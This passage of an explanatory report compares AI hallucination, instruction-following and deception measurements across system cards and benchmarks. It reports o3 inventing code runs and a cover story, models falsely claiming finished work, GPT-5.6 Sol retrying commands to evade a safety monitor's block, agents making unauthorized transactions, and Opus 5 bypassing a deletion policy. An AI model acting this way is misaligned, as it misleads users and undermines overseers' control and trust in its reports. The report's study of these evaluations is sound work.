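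The graders would probably rank differently if benign additions were acceptable. Only 13 of R1's 50 summaries would then be faulty, and a grader that passed all 50 would be right 74% of the time. If HHEM's 88% refers to the same 50 summaries, HHEM must have flagged at least 40 of them, so at least 27 of its flags would be false alarms. By the same reasoning, it passed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries that people marked as hallucinated, so V3's 3.9% hallucination rate may well be an undercount.

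Changing the grader narrowed the gap between R1 and V3 but did not reverse it. When Vectara used a method from Google to average the verdicts of two model graders, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, depending on the pair of graders, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1's rate was about 1.5 times V3's, instead of nearly four times.

Whether the hallucination rate rose or fell from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 depended on the grader. The rate rose from 1.5% to 2.4% with HHEM but fell with all three pairs of model graders, for example from 1.49% to 1.00%. Each of these differences amounts to fewer than ten summaries, and Vectara considered it too early to conclude anything about reasoning models from them.

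### Should benign additions count?

Someone who has never heard of *Weekly Idol* benefits from knowing that the show is South Korean. A human editor might well add the same detail, and it seems harsh to call a model unreliable for doing so. For readers who want to learn about the subject and have no special interest in the document, R1's additions are mostly helpful.

A lawyer who asks for a summary of a police report needs to know what the report contains. If the report mentions only "plants" and the summary uses the word "cannabis", the lawyer may think the police identified the drug in writing, which could be the point in dispute. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's notes needs to know whether a diagnosis is in the notes or the model inferred it from the medication. Such an addition can mislead even if it is true, because the reader assumes it comes from the document.

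It also matters whether anyone can check the addition, because a model that fills gaps from general knowledge will sometimes fill them wrongly. The annotators could look up a television show, but anyone checking a detail added to a summary of a private contract would have to ask the people involved.

Vectara has good reason to count benign additions as hallucinations on its own test. It instructs the model to use only the passage, and the current instructions also forbid inference and the use of internal knowledge, so a model that adds "South Korean" has broken a rule. The resulting rate is useful to people who need that rule followed, but it greatly exaggerates how often R1 would misinform someone who never set it.

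### The new articles of November 2025

By late 2025, so many models had very low hallucination rates that the leaderboard barely separated them, so Vectara replaced the articles. The new set has more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, such as a page from a technical manual explaining how a chip chooses its boot mode. The longest run to 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

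The instructions also changed, and now limit a summary to 20% of the article's length. The detector appears to have changed too, since the August leaderboard used HHEM-2.1 and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 for the current one. We therefore can't say exactly how much of any difference between the old and new rates comes from the articles. But Vectara found higher rates on longer and more complex articles, so the articles probably account for a good part of it.

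| Model | Original articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high) or 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |

The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, hardly changed and was the lowest at launch. The rates for the other models in the table at least doubled, and GPT-5's rose at least sevenfold if the new figure is for the "high" setting. Each row compares a model with itself, so these increases can't show whether the models got worse.

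The change between OpenAI's models also depends on which set of articles is used. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the rate fell from 2.0% to 1.4% on the original articles but reportedly rose from 5.6% to 15.1% on the new ones. Vectara's announcement confirms that GPT-5's rate on the new articles was above 10%.

The rise on the new set is much stronger evidence of a real difference between the two models than the fall on the old one. The gap of 9.5 percentage points on the new set amounts to more than 700 summaries, while the gap on the old set amounts to five or six. But the new set includes many long and difficult documents, summarized under strict instructions. The old set is a better guide for someone who wants a summary of a 200-word news story, and the two models are practically level on it.

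The apparent increase is much larger when results from the two sets of articles are mixed. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6% on the old articles, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% on the new ones. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that Google's models had become about five times as likely to depart from the source text in a few months, but most of the difference could come from the change of test.

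Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this stops outsiders from checking HHEM's results. Vectara published the summaries of the original articles, and the FaithBench annotators worked from those.

### Google's FACTS Grounding test

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, also measures faithfulness to long documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, released in December 2025. People wrote requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question, each based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model has to respond using the document alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each check whether every claim in the response is supported by the prompt or needs no support.

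A response also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is clean and renewable but "has some challenges too". This rule stops models from scoring well by saying almost nothing, but it also means the failure rate includes some off-task answers as well as unfaithful ones.

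The rates below are 100% minus the published scores, which have margins of error of 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Earlier model | Failure rate | Later model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | GPT-5 | 30.4% |
| o3 | 63.8% | GPT-5 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 45.2% | Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.9% |

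GPT-5 was more faithful than o3 on both FACTS Grounding and Vectara's original articles. But the FACTS results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 conflict with those from Vectara's new articles, even though both tests use long documents and forbid outside knowledge. FACTS includes questions and rewrites as well as summaries, and the graders may treat benign additions differently. GPT-5 also grades itself, which could raise its score because models tend to favor their own output. Cheng and colleagues use two graders to reduce this bias.

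GPT-5.1's failure rate was about 20 points higher than GPT-5's, but this result is also hard to interpret because the published score does not separate unfaithful responses from those that were merely too vague.

Changing the graders can affect a measured failure rate more than changing the model. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8% for the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version of the test, or a failure rate of 12.2%. On the second version, which uses the same prompts with new graders and new grading instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate is 25.8%. The two results may come from slightly different versions of the model, but the new graders could account for the whole increase.

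Cheng and colleagues tested possible graders on 320 responses that people had already assessed. Their published accuracy figures imply that people found 68 of these responses, or 21%, to be unfaithful. The three graders from the first version would have flagged an average of 14% of the 320 responses, and the two from the second version 30%. So the old graders were too lenient and the new ones are too strict, at least on this sample. The new graders judged 76% and 72% of the responses correctly. Passing every response would have been correct for 79% of them, though it would have caught no errors.

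### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues, from Vectara and three universities, tested existing detectors, including HHEM, on four collections of summaries and found all the detectors mediocre. They tried to build a better grader, FaithJudge, which uses a language model. Before the model grades a summary, FaithJudge gives it other models' summaries of the same article, with the passages that human annotators marked as hallucinations and the labels they chose.

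Tamber and colleagues found that the examples made grading more accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a grader catches and the share of consistent ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. On FaithBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored at most 69% without the examples and 84% with them. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed six and the leaderboard reversed 16.

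The 84% figure excludes questionable and benign cases. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, so its rates count some benign additions but not others. FaithJudge also requires human labels for every article in the test, so extending it to new documents is expensive.

FaithJudge's leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions about supplied passages, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The overall hallucination rate was 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 11.9% for GPT-4.5. The trend is fairly flat, as it was for OpenAI's models on Vectara's original articles, but the rates are much higher, mainly because the tests include harder material. GPT-4o failed on 29 of the 72 FaithBench articles, or 40%, compared with 1.5% of Vectara's original set.

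On the same leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a failure rate of 7.6%, compared with 10.2% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer model did no better on summaries, failing on 32 of 222 while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 31. The improvement came from business descriptions written from structured data, where failures fell from 20 to six out of 150.

### From 2025 to late 2026

The evidence on faithfulness through the end of 2025 is mixed. The large improvements came early, when Google's models caught up with OpenAI's on short news articles and Anthropic's closed most of the gap. Some later models were more faithful than their predecessors and others less, and for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the result depends on the test.

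Vectara still maintains its leaderboard, which DEV.co lists as last updated in May 2026. The FACTS and FaithJudge results described here date from 2025, so they include none of the models that gave far fewer wrong answers to short factual questions in the autumn of 2026. Those gains may not carry over to summaries, because a model that can recall more facts can also add more true details that the source document doesn't contain.

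## Off-task answers and invented actions

A model that writes 70 words when the user asked for no more than 50 has broken an instruction, but everything it wrote may be true. A model that reports that its code passed tests it never ran has made a false statement about its own work rather than about history or law. Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include the first error, and AI companies disagree about what to call the second. This affects reported trends because models have improved greatly on some of these errors and become worse on others, and these changes haven't always matched changes in their factual accuracy.

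### A correct answer that exceeds a word limit

Suppose a student asks a model to explain in no more than 50 words why the sky is blue. The model correctly explains that air scatters blue light more than red, but it uses 70 words. Huang and colleagues would count this answer as a faithfulness hallucination, and so would HAD.

The argument for counting off-task answers as hallucinations is that the user supplies the instruction, just as they supply the article when asking for a summary. If a true addition to a summary counts as a hallucination, as it does for Vectara, it may seem inconsistent to excuse an answer that exceeds its word limit because the extra words are true.

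A true addition to a summary can mislead readers about what the article contains, but a 70-word explanation of blue light that exceeds the word limit teaches the student nothing false. The limit is a request, so the explanation can't contradict it. Readers can also detect the extra length by counting words, whereas they can't recognize an invented date just by looking at it.

The case against counting is stronger for the word limit, but it doesn't extend to every off-task answer. Suppose someone asks for the population of Georgia, meaning the US state, and the model replies "about 3.7 million". That figure is roughly right for the country, but the reader will come away believing that the state has about a third of its actual population.

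A tester can separate these cases by reading each answer together with its question and checking whether the two together state or imply anything false. Under that rule, the Georgia answer is a factual fabrication and the long explanation is not a hallucination. A 70-word explanation that begins "Here is the answer in under 50 words" would also count as a hallucination. The extra length is still only a broken instruction, but the opening falsely describes the output, and many users would accept it without counting.

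### How instruction following has changed

Instruction following has not consistently improved or worsened across model generations. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that measures whether models obey a user's constraints while solving mathematics problems. Models often became worse at this when they wrote longer reasoning or were trained to reason better. A model could therefore solve more problems than its predecessor but break more instructions, and a tester who counts broken instructions as hallucinations might report that it hallucinates more.

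The result can also depend on whose instructions the tester checks. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported progress in following instructions, but also that gpt-5-main had regressed on tests of what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, under which a model should put its system message ahead of the user's instructions. In one test, the system message forbids the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make the model write it anyway. A model that became more obedient to users in general could easily do worse on such a test.

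To compare GPT-5.5, released in 2026, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI had each model continue coding sessions by its own staff from the same points, then used a monitoring program to look for misbehavior. GPT-5.5 more often ignored limits that users had set on changes to the code, and more often took action when the user was only asking a question. Nearly all of the misbehavior was of low severity. Individual factual claims became more accurate in the same release.

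Claude Mythos 5.1 showed the reverse pattern. It gave more wrong answers to short factual questions than Mythos 5, but it was much less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit constraints in Anthropic's automated audit. In that audit, one model plays the user in thousands of simulated scenarios and another scores the tested model's behavior. Counting ignored constraints as hallucinations would make GPT-5.5 look worse than its factual claims suggest, and Mythos 5.1 look better.

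These results don't show how large the change is. OpenAI's system card describes it without giving numbers, and Anthropic's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The audit's judge scores every conversation on nearly every type of behavior, even if the scenario gave the model no occasion for it, so a low score may partly reflect how seldom the problem could have arisen.

By September 2026 OpenAI's models had improved on several related tests. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. At its maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. OpenAI found no such attempts by GPT-6 Astra. In simulated office work, under a policy on when the agent should ask for approval, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 7.4% for Sol to 4.3% for Astra.

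Those last failures are a good reason not to count every ignored instruction as a hallucination. An agent that spends a user's money without permission may do more harm than one that gets a date wrong, but few people would call the purchase a hallucination. A hallucination rate that included such actions would be less informative about both problems.

The effect on a trend would also depend on how many instructions the tester gives. A model that follows each of ten instructions 97% of the time breaks at least one of them in 26% of its answers, if the failures are independent. Suppose its successor follows each instruction 98% of the time, but the tester now gives 20 of them. The successor breaks at least one in 33% of its answers. Suppose also that the share of answers containing a false statement falls from 10% to 5%. The successor is better in both respects, yet the share of answers with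 at least one of the two faults rises from 34% to 37%.

### Reports of work that never happened

Unlike the long explanation, an invented action or input is a false statement about what the model did or was given, and the user often has no way to check it.

The best-known examples of invented actions come from o3. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of the model before its release in April 2025 and found that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model gave a large number and claimed to have checked that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model said it had made a copying error and that the original number was lost because it had closed the program.

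In the GPT-5 system card four months later, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished, or fabricated past experiences. OpenAI had tried to train this behavior out of gpt-5-thinking by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that required network access the model didn't have. Others required a web browser that OpenAI had disabled, or referred to material OpenAI had removed from the request.

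The tests OpenAI then ran followed similar lines. The table shows the share of responses that it classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

When the chart questions came without a chart, o3 responded deceptively almost nine times out of ten, and gpt-5-thinking did so about one time in eleven. This improvement is much larger than the one on SimpleQA in the same system card.

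Some of the gain may be specific to situations like those in training. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, for example because a detail is missing or a premise is false. The abstention rate on these questions rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking, even though gpt-5-thinking had become very good at noticing a missing image.

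The difference was also smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI ran a monitor over the written reasoning from a large, representative set of ChatGPT conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. That is a fall of 56%, compared with 64% to 90% on the three tests in the table. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive cases. The proportion of correct flags could be lower in real traffic if deception is rarer there.

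One type of deception became more common with gpt-5-thinking. The model left out citations that its system prompt required, often because there were no relevant sources to cite. This is closer to ignoring an instruction than to making a false report, so OpenAI's deception rate includes some failures that HAD would classify as faithfulness hallucinations.

### Missing tools and missing files

Anthropic has run similar tests but classifies them differently. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 divides hallucinations into two types. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as a wrong date or a fabricated citation, which Anthropic regards as a problem of the model knowing what it knows. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own circumstances, such as acting as if it had a tool that nobody had connected, which Anthropic describes as a problem of self-awareness.

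Two sets of 500 prompts measure "missing-context hallucinations". In the first, a user asks the model to run code, read a file, enter a command or query a database, but the model has no tool for the task. The response counts as a hallucination if the model leads the user to believe that it used a tool and makes up the result. In the second set, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or text that should have been filled in on a template. The honest response is to ask for what is missing.

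Anthropic publishes the share of prompts on which each model did not hallucinate. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the rates below.

| Model | Invented the result of a missing tool | Invented missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Mythos 5 invented missing material twice as often as Opus 4.8 and three times as often as Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On missing tools, Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 4.8 but about as well as Mythos Preview, so the comparison depends on which predecessor is used.

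Anthropic links this to the model's results on factual questions. Mythos 5 tends to attempt an answer rather than decline. This helps when the model knows the fact, and it improved one of Anthropic's measures of honesty by giving Mythos 5 a higher share of correct answers than any earlier Claude model on three of four factual tests. The tendency worsened another honesty measure because, when the file isn't there, any answer the model attempts is invented.

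The tool test makes earlier progress look larger than it was. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so that model was bound to score badly. Opus 4.6 also scored lower than the older Opus 4.5, at 35.1%, and the selection could fully explain that difference. Anthropic did not use the four models in the table to choose the prompts, so comparing them with one another is fairer.

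This series appears to stop with Mythos 5, because the sections on honesty and hallucinations in Anthropic's July and September system cards contain no missing-context test. In the Mythos Preview results, "input hallucination" referred to the two sets of prompts about missing tools and material. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 still uses the term, but for a score in the automated audit that covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Under this new meaning, a model that misquotes a file it did receive would count, although it has been unfaithful to a supplied text and has not invented a file.

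On the newer measure, Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. Anthropic also found that it was less likely to falsely claim that a task was complete, successful or verified. Mythos 5.1 therefore gave more wrong answers about the world but fewer false accounts of its inputs and work.

Anthropic also used an automated classifier to flag training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The classifier flagged between 0.16% and 0.30% of episodes for other recent models, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1.

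A related evaluation shows how much the hallucination rate can depend on whether omissions count. Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session that had gone wrong, for example because some tests had failed, and asked them to summarize the work. It chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, and some of the requests began by praising the work. A summary failed if it did not mention the problem. Earlier Claude models failed more than half the time. Mythos 5 failed far less often than most of them, but slightly more often than Opus 4.8. A summary that leaves out a failed test may contain no false sentence, so some of these failures would not be hallucinations under the definition of Liu and colleagues, which requires a false claim.

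### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's newest results on invented actions are in the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026. In a set of coding tasks, OpenAI counted misleading statements in each model's final message, including false claims of completed actions, checks, tool access or ongoing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra.

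In a second test, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI measured how often the model's final message failed to acknowledge this. Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra, again at maximum effort.

The ratios suggest a large improvement, but they don't show how common either problem is. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. OpenAI picked the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest reports, and it ran both tests without its products' standard instructions against deception. Both choices probably made the rates higher than users would experience.

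The search test also counts omissions as failures. A model that answers correctly from memory but never mentions that it couldn't search fails the test, even though it said nothing false. Its answer may still mislead a user who assumes it is up to date. A definition based on false claims would exclude some of Sol's failures, which might change the ratio between the two models.

### One improvement, two records

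In its system card, OpenAI reports its tests of missing images, broken tools and coding work under "deception", separately from its hallucination results. Anthropic reports its tests of missing tools and attachments under "hallucination". The table shows where each company has reported the main kinds of error.

| Error | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in an answer from memory | Hallucinations | Factual hallucinations |
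| Description of an image or file that the user never attached | Deception | Situational hallucinations |
| Made-up result from a tool that is missing or broken | Deception | Situational hallucinations |
| False report of finished work | Deception | Misleading users |

If both companies trained a new model that stopped describing images it never received, Anthropic's hallucination results would improve, while OpenAI would report the improvement under deception. Something like this happened with GPT-5. Its deception rate on missing images fell from 87% to 9%, the largest improvement on any of OpenAI's deception tests, but the hallucination section of its system card doesn't include this result.

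Anthropic, by contrast, reported Mythos 5's rise in invented attachments and conversations among its hallucination results. OpenAI would have reported the same result as a rise in deception. A comparison of the two companies' "hallucination" results would therefore include Anthropic's setback but omit OpenAI's improvement, even though both concern models that respond to something that isn't there.

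Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic consistently separates hallucination from deception. In the deception section of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that earlier models would "hallucinate" when a tool was unreliable or an image was missing. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a hallucination benchmark that tests whether the model misrepresents its own capabilities, but the system card counts false claims about access to tools as deception. Anthropic classes pretending to be human as a situational hallucination but calls the test for it "Lying about identity". In that test, the developer's instructions give the model a human persona, such as a named counselor, and sometimes tell it to conceal that it is an AI. A model that follows those instructions isn't obviously confused about its situation.

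OpenAI has also classified ordinary factual errors as deception. The apparent rise in "fabricated facts" from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 came from its checks for deceptive behavior, not from its hallucination tests. OpenAI cautions that removing personal details from the conversations may produce false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models. For example, if the software removes the name of a user's employer from an earlier message but leaves it in the reply, a grader might conclude that the model made it up.

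OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again, and the estimated rates of misbehavior differed from those in the original conversations. The model was the same, so such differences reflect the method rather than progress. The apparent rise is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 fabricated more facts. If the rise is real, it belongs with the other evidence on factual fabrication, but OpenAI reports it only in the alignment section of the system card.

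### Whether intent can mark the line

In everyday speech, a lie differs from a mistake in that the speaker knows the statement is false. One could apply the same distinction to models, so that a model hallucinates when it has no indication that a statement is false and deceives when it has one.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to deceive. The model might have picked up the pattern from deceptive text in its training data, or learned it through reinforcement learning because a false report sometimes fooled the grader and earned a reward. Anthropic's definition is closer to the everyday meaning of deception. Its automated audit has a score for "user deception", which Anthropic defines as intentional, and separate scores for input hallucinations and false claims of completion.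 All three appear under the heading "Misleading users".

Applying a definition based on intent requires evidence about what the model "believed". For a program, this can only mean that it contained information contradicting its statement and that this information influenced what it wrote. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the model's written reasoning, its answers to reworded questions and its internal calculations.

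A model's written reasoning gives the most direct evidence of why it claims to have done something it didn't do. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to work out the result of some code by carrying out every step exactly as written, a task beyond its abilities. When a model without written reasoning claims to have done such a task, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover found that a reasoning model's steps often show that the deception is intentional.

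This evidence depends on the models' written reasoning being candid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A count of deception based on such reasoning could therefore fall even if the model's behavior had not changed. That is a less likely explanation for the earlier fall from 4.8% to 2.1%, because OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was, on average, more revealing than o3's. The fourfold difference on Astra's coding test concerns the final message, so it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

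Transluce suggested that some of o3's false accounts arose because the system discards the model's reasoning before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model found an answer, the model has no record of its reasoning and may produce a plausible story, which would be a fabrication but hardly a lie.

The second approach compares what a model writes in different circumstances. MASK, a test that Anthropic uses, records what a model states without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt steered it toward conspiracy theories, it wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked. Anthropic found that the model recognized such claims as false in its reasoning but treated the request as "low-harm". In this case, both the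 contradictions and the reasoning suggest that the model knew the claims were false, so "hallucination" seems the wrong word.

A test of false premises is harder to interpret. Anthropic asks a model directly about something fictitious ("Does X exist?") and then asks a question that assumes it exists ("How is X usually applied?"). Anthropic considers the model dishonest if it rejects the premise in the first case but goes along with it in the second, because the model is accepting something it knows to be false. But the model might answer the second question without using the information behind its first answer. People also sometimes repeat a false premise when they aren't paying attention to it.

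The third kind of evidence comes from the model's internal activity. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that briefly describes this activity in words at each point in a text. In some cases where the model invented facts, the descriptions indicated that it represented them as fabricated. In another case, a policy stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and it used a workaround without asking for permission. The descriptions from just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved the deletion, although the user had not.

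The intent standard would classify the invented facts as deception and the invented approval as a hallucination. The evidence is preliminary, since most of it comes from an early version of Opus 5 and from conversations that Anthropic's monitors had already flagged as concerning. The descriptions are also a model's interpretation and may be wrong. Even so, they suggest that one model can produce both kinds of false statement, and a user who saw only the output could not tell them apart.

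Intent is therefore a poor criterion for classifying false reports when measuring trends. It would split similar reports between two records, and the methods for judging intent mostly require access that only a model's developer has. It is much easier to check the log of a model's actions to see whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.

Intent still matters for choosing a remedy. If a model represents its report as false, developers can reward it for admitting failure, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking. If a model acts on an approval that was never given but that it represents as real, this reward may not help, because the model has not detected a failure to admit. A separate program that checks for a real approval before the model deletes anything would work in either case.

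## Whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more

The press reports of 2025 were largely about reasoning models, which suggested that reasoning itself might be making models hallucinate. That idea combines three claims:

- Some reasoning models scored worse than earlier models.
- Reasoning caused the difference.
- The effect holds for every category of error.

Some reasoning models have scored worse than other models on hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 on PersonQA, and DeepSeek's R1 added more unsupported material to summaries than V3. It is much harder to establish whether reasoning caused these results, and the evidence differs for recalling facts, deciding whether to answer, and keeping to a supplied text.

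### Why released models can't settle the cause

The rise from o1 to o3 can't show whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more, because both are reasoning models. Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model is more informative, but the two may also differ in size, training text and how much their developer rewarded caution, and any of these can change the error rate.

The 2025 blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* concludes that reasoning probably didn't cause OpenAI's results. It points out that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also began to refuse less and make more errors, while GPT-4.5 refused less and made fewer errors. This is good evidence that a model can become too willing to guess without reasoning training, but it doesn't rule out that reasoning training has the same effect.

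Researchers can better isolate the effect of reasoning by experimenting on a single model. They can test it before and after reasoning training, in which a developer rewards the model for correct answers reached through written steps or has it imitate such steps. They can also take a model that has already had this training and turn off the written steps or vary their length. The two kinds of experiment can give different results, because training may change a model's answers even when it writes no steps.

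### Summaries with and without reasoning

Vectara compared four reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers on its original set of short articles.

| Ordinary model | Hallucination rate | Reasoning model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
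| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair. The differences for OpenAI and Google each amount to fewer than ten summaries, but those for Qwen and DeepSeek are far too large to be chance. Still, the rate rose more than fivefold at one developer and by about 40% at another. That would be odd if writing out steps had one uniform effect, so something else about these models probably matters too.

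Vectara then ran an experiment on V3. For each article, it put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate run, it only told V3 to think step by step. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3% with R1's reasoning and to 1.5% with the step-by-step instruction. The fall to 3.3% means about half a dozen fewer summaries with hallucinations, which could be chance, but the fall to 1.5% means about 20 or more fewer and is probably real.

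V3 did not do worse with written reasoning steps, which suggests that such steps alone don't make a model stray from its source. GPT-5's results on the same articles also suggest this, since its hallucination rate was lower at its "high" reasoning setting than at "minimal". However, Vectara asked for a concise summary when it supplied R1's reasoning, and a shorter summary has less room for additions.

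The experiment does not show whether R1's training was responsible, which Vectara offers only as a hypothesis. V3 never received that training, so giving it R1's reasoning could not reproduce any habits R1 learned for writing final answers. One such habit might be adding helpful background, which would fit the benign additions that Vectara's annotators found. A direct test would be to run R1 with its reasoning left blank. If its hallucination rate stayed near 14%, the training would be the likely cause. If the rate dropped to about 4%, the written reasoning would matter, but only when R1 used its own.

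### Recalling facts

Reasoning often helps a model answer simple factual questions, depending on how the developer trained it. This may seem surprising because an obscure person's date of birth, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, can't be deduced.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger, easier question set. It grouped the models by training method. Some developers first train a model to imitate worked examples of reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use only one of these stages. The table gives the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

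| Reasoning training | Models | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

R1 is one of the models that improved. It answered 28.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. Although R1's summaries were less faithful than V3's, it recalled more facts, so reasoning models are not worse in every category.

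Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but a model can also lose accuracy by giving no answer. In one example, a model repeated the same invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space. They found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of the SimpleQA failures of a model trained only with reinforcement learning, and in 5.6% for a model that had both training stages. They acknowledge that they used released models and did not control the training data, so the training method may not be the whole explanation.

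Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Thinking to Recall* by using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B on simple factual questions. All three were more likely to produce the correct answer with reasoning on, both in a single attempt and in up to 100 attempts.

Part of the benefit did not depend on the reasoning's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with this filler. Each extra word gives the model another round of calculation before it answers. The benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

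The content of real reasoning helped further. Writing down related facts made the model more likely to produce the one it needed, just as remembering the other members of a band can bring back the drummer's name. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted short lists of these facts and gave them to the model with reasoning off, the lists provided most of the benefit. But some of the facts the model generates are false, and when its reasoning contained a false fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be false too.

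Reasoning can therefore have a positive net effect even though it turns some correct answers into wrong ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with reasoning on and off.

| Qwen3 model size (parameters) | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain in accuracy |
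|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 points |
| 8 billion | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 points |
| 32 billion | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 points |

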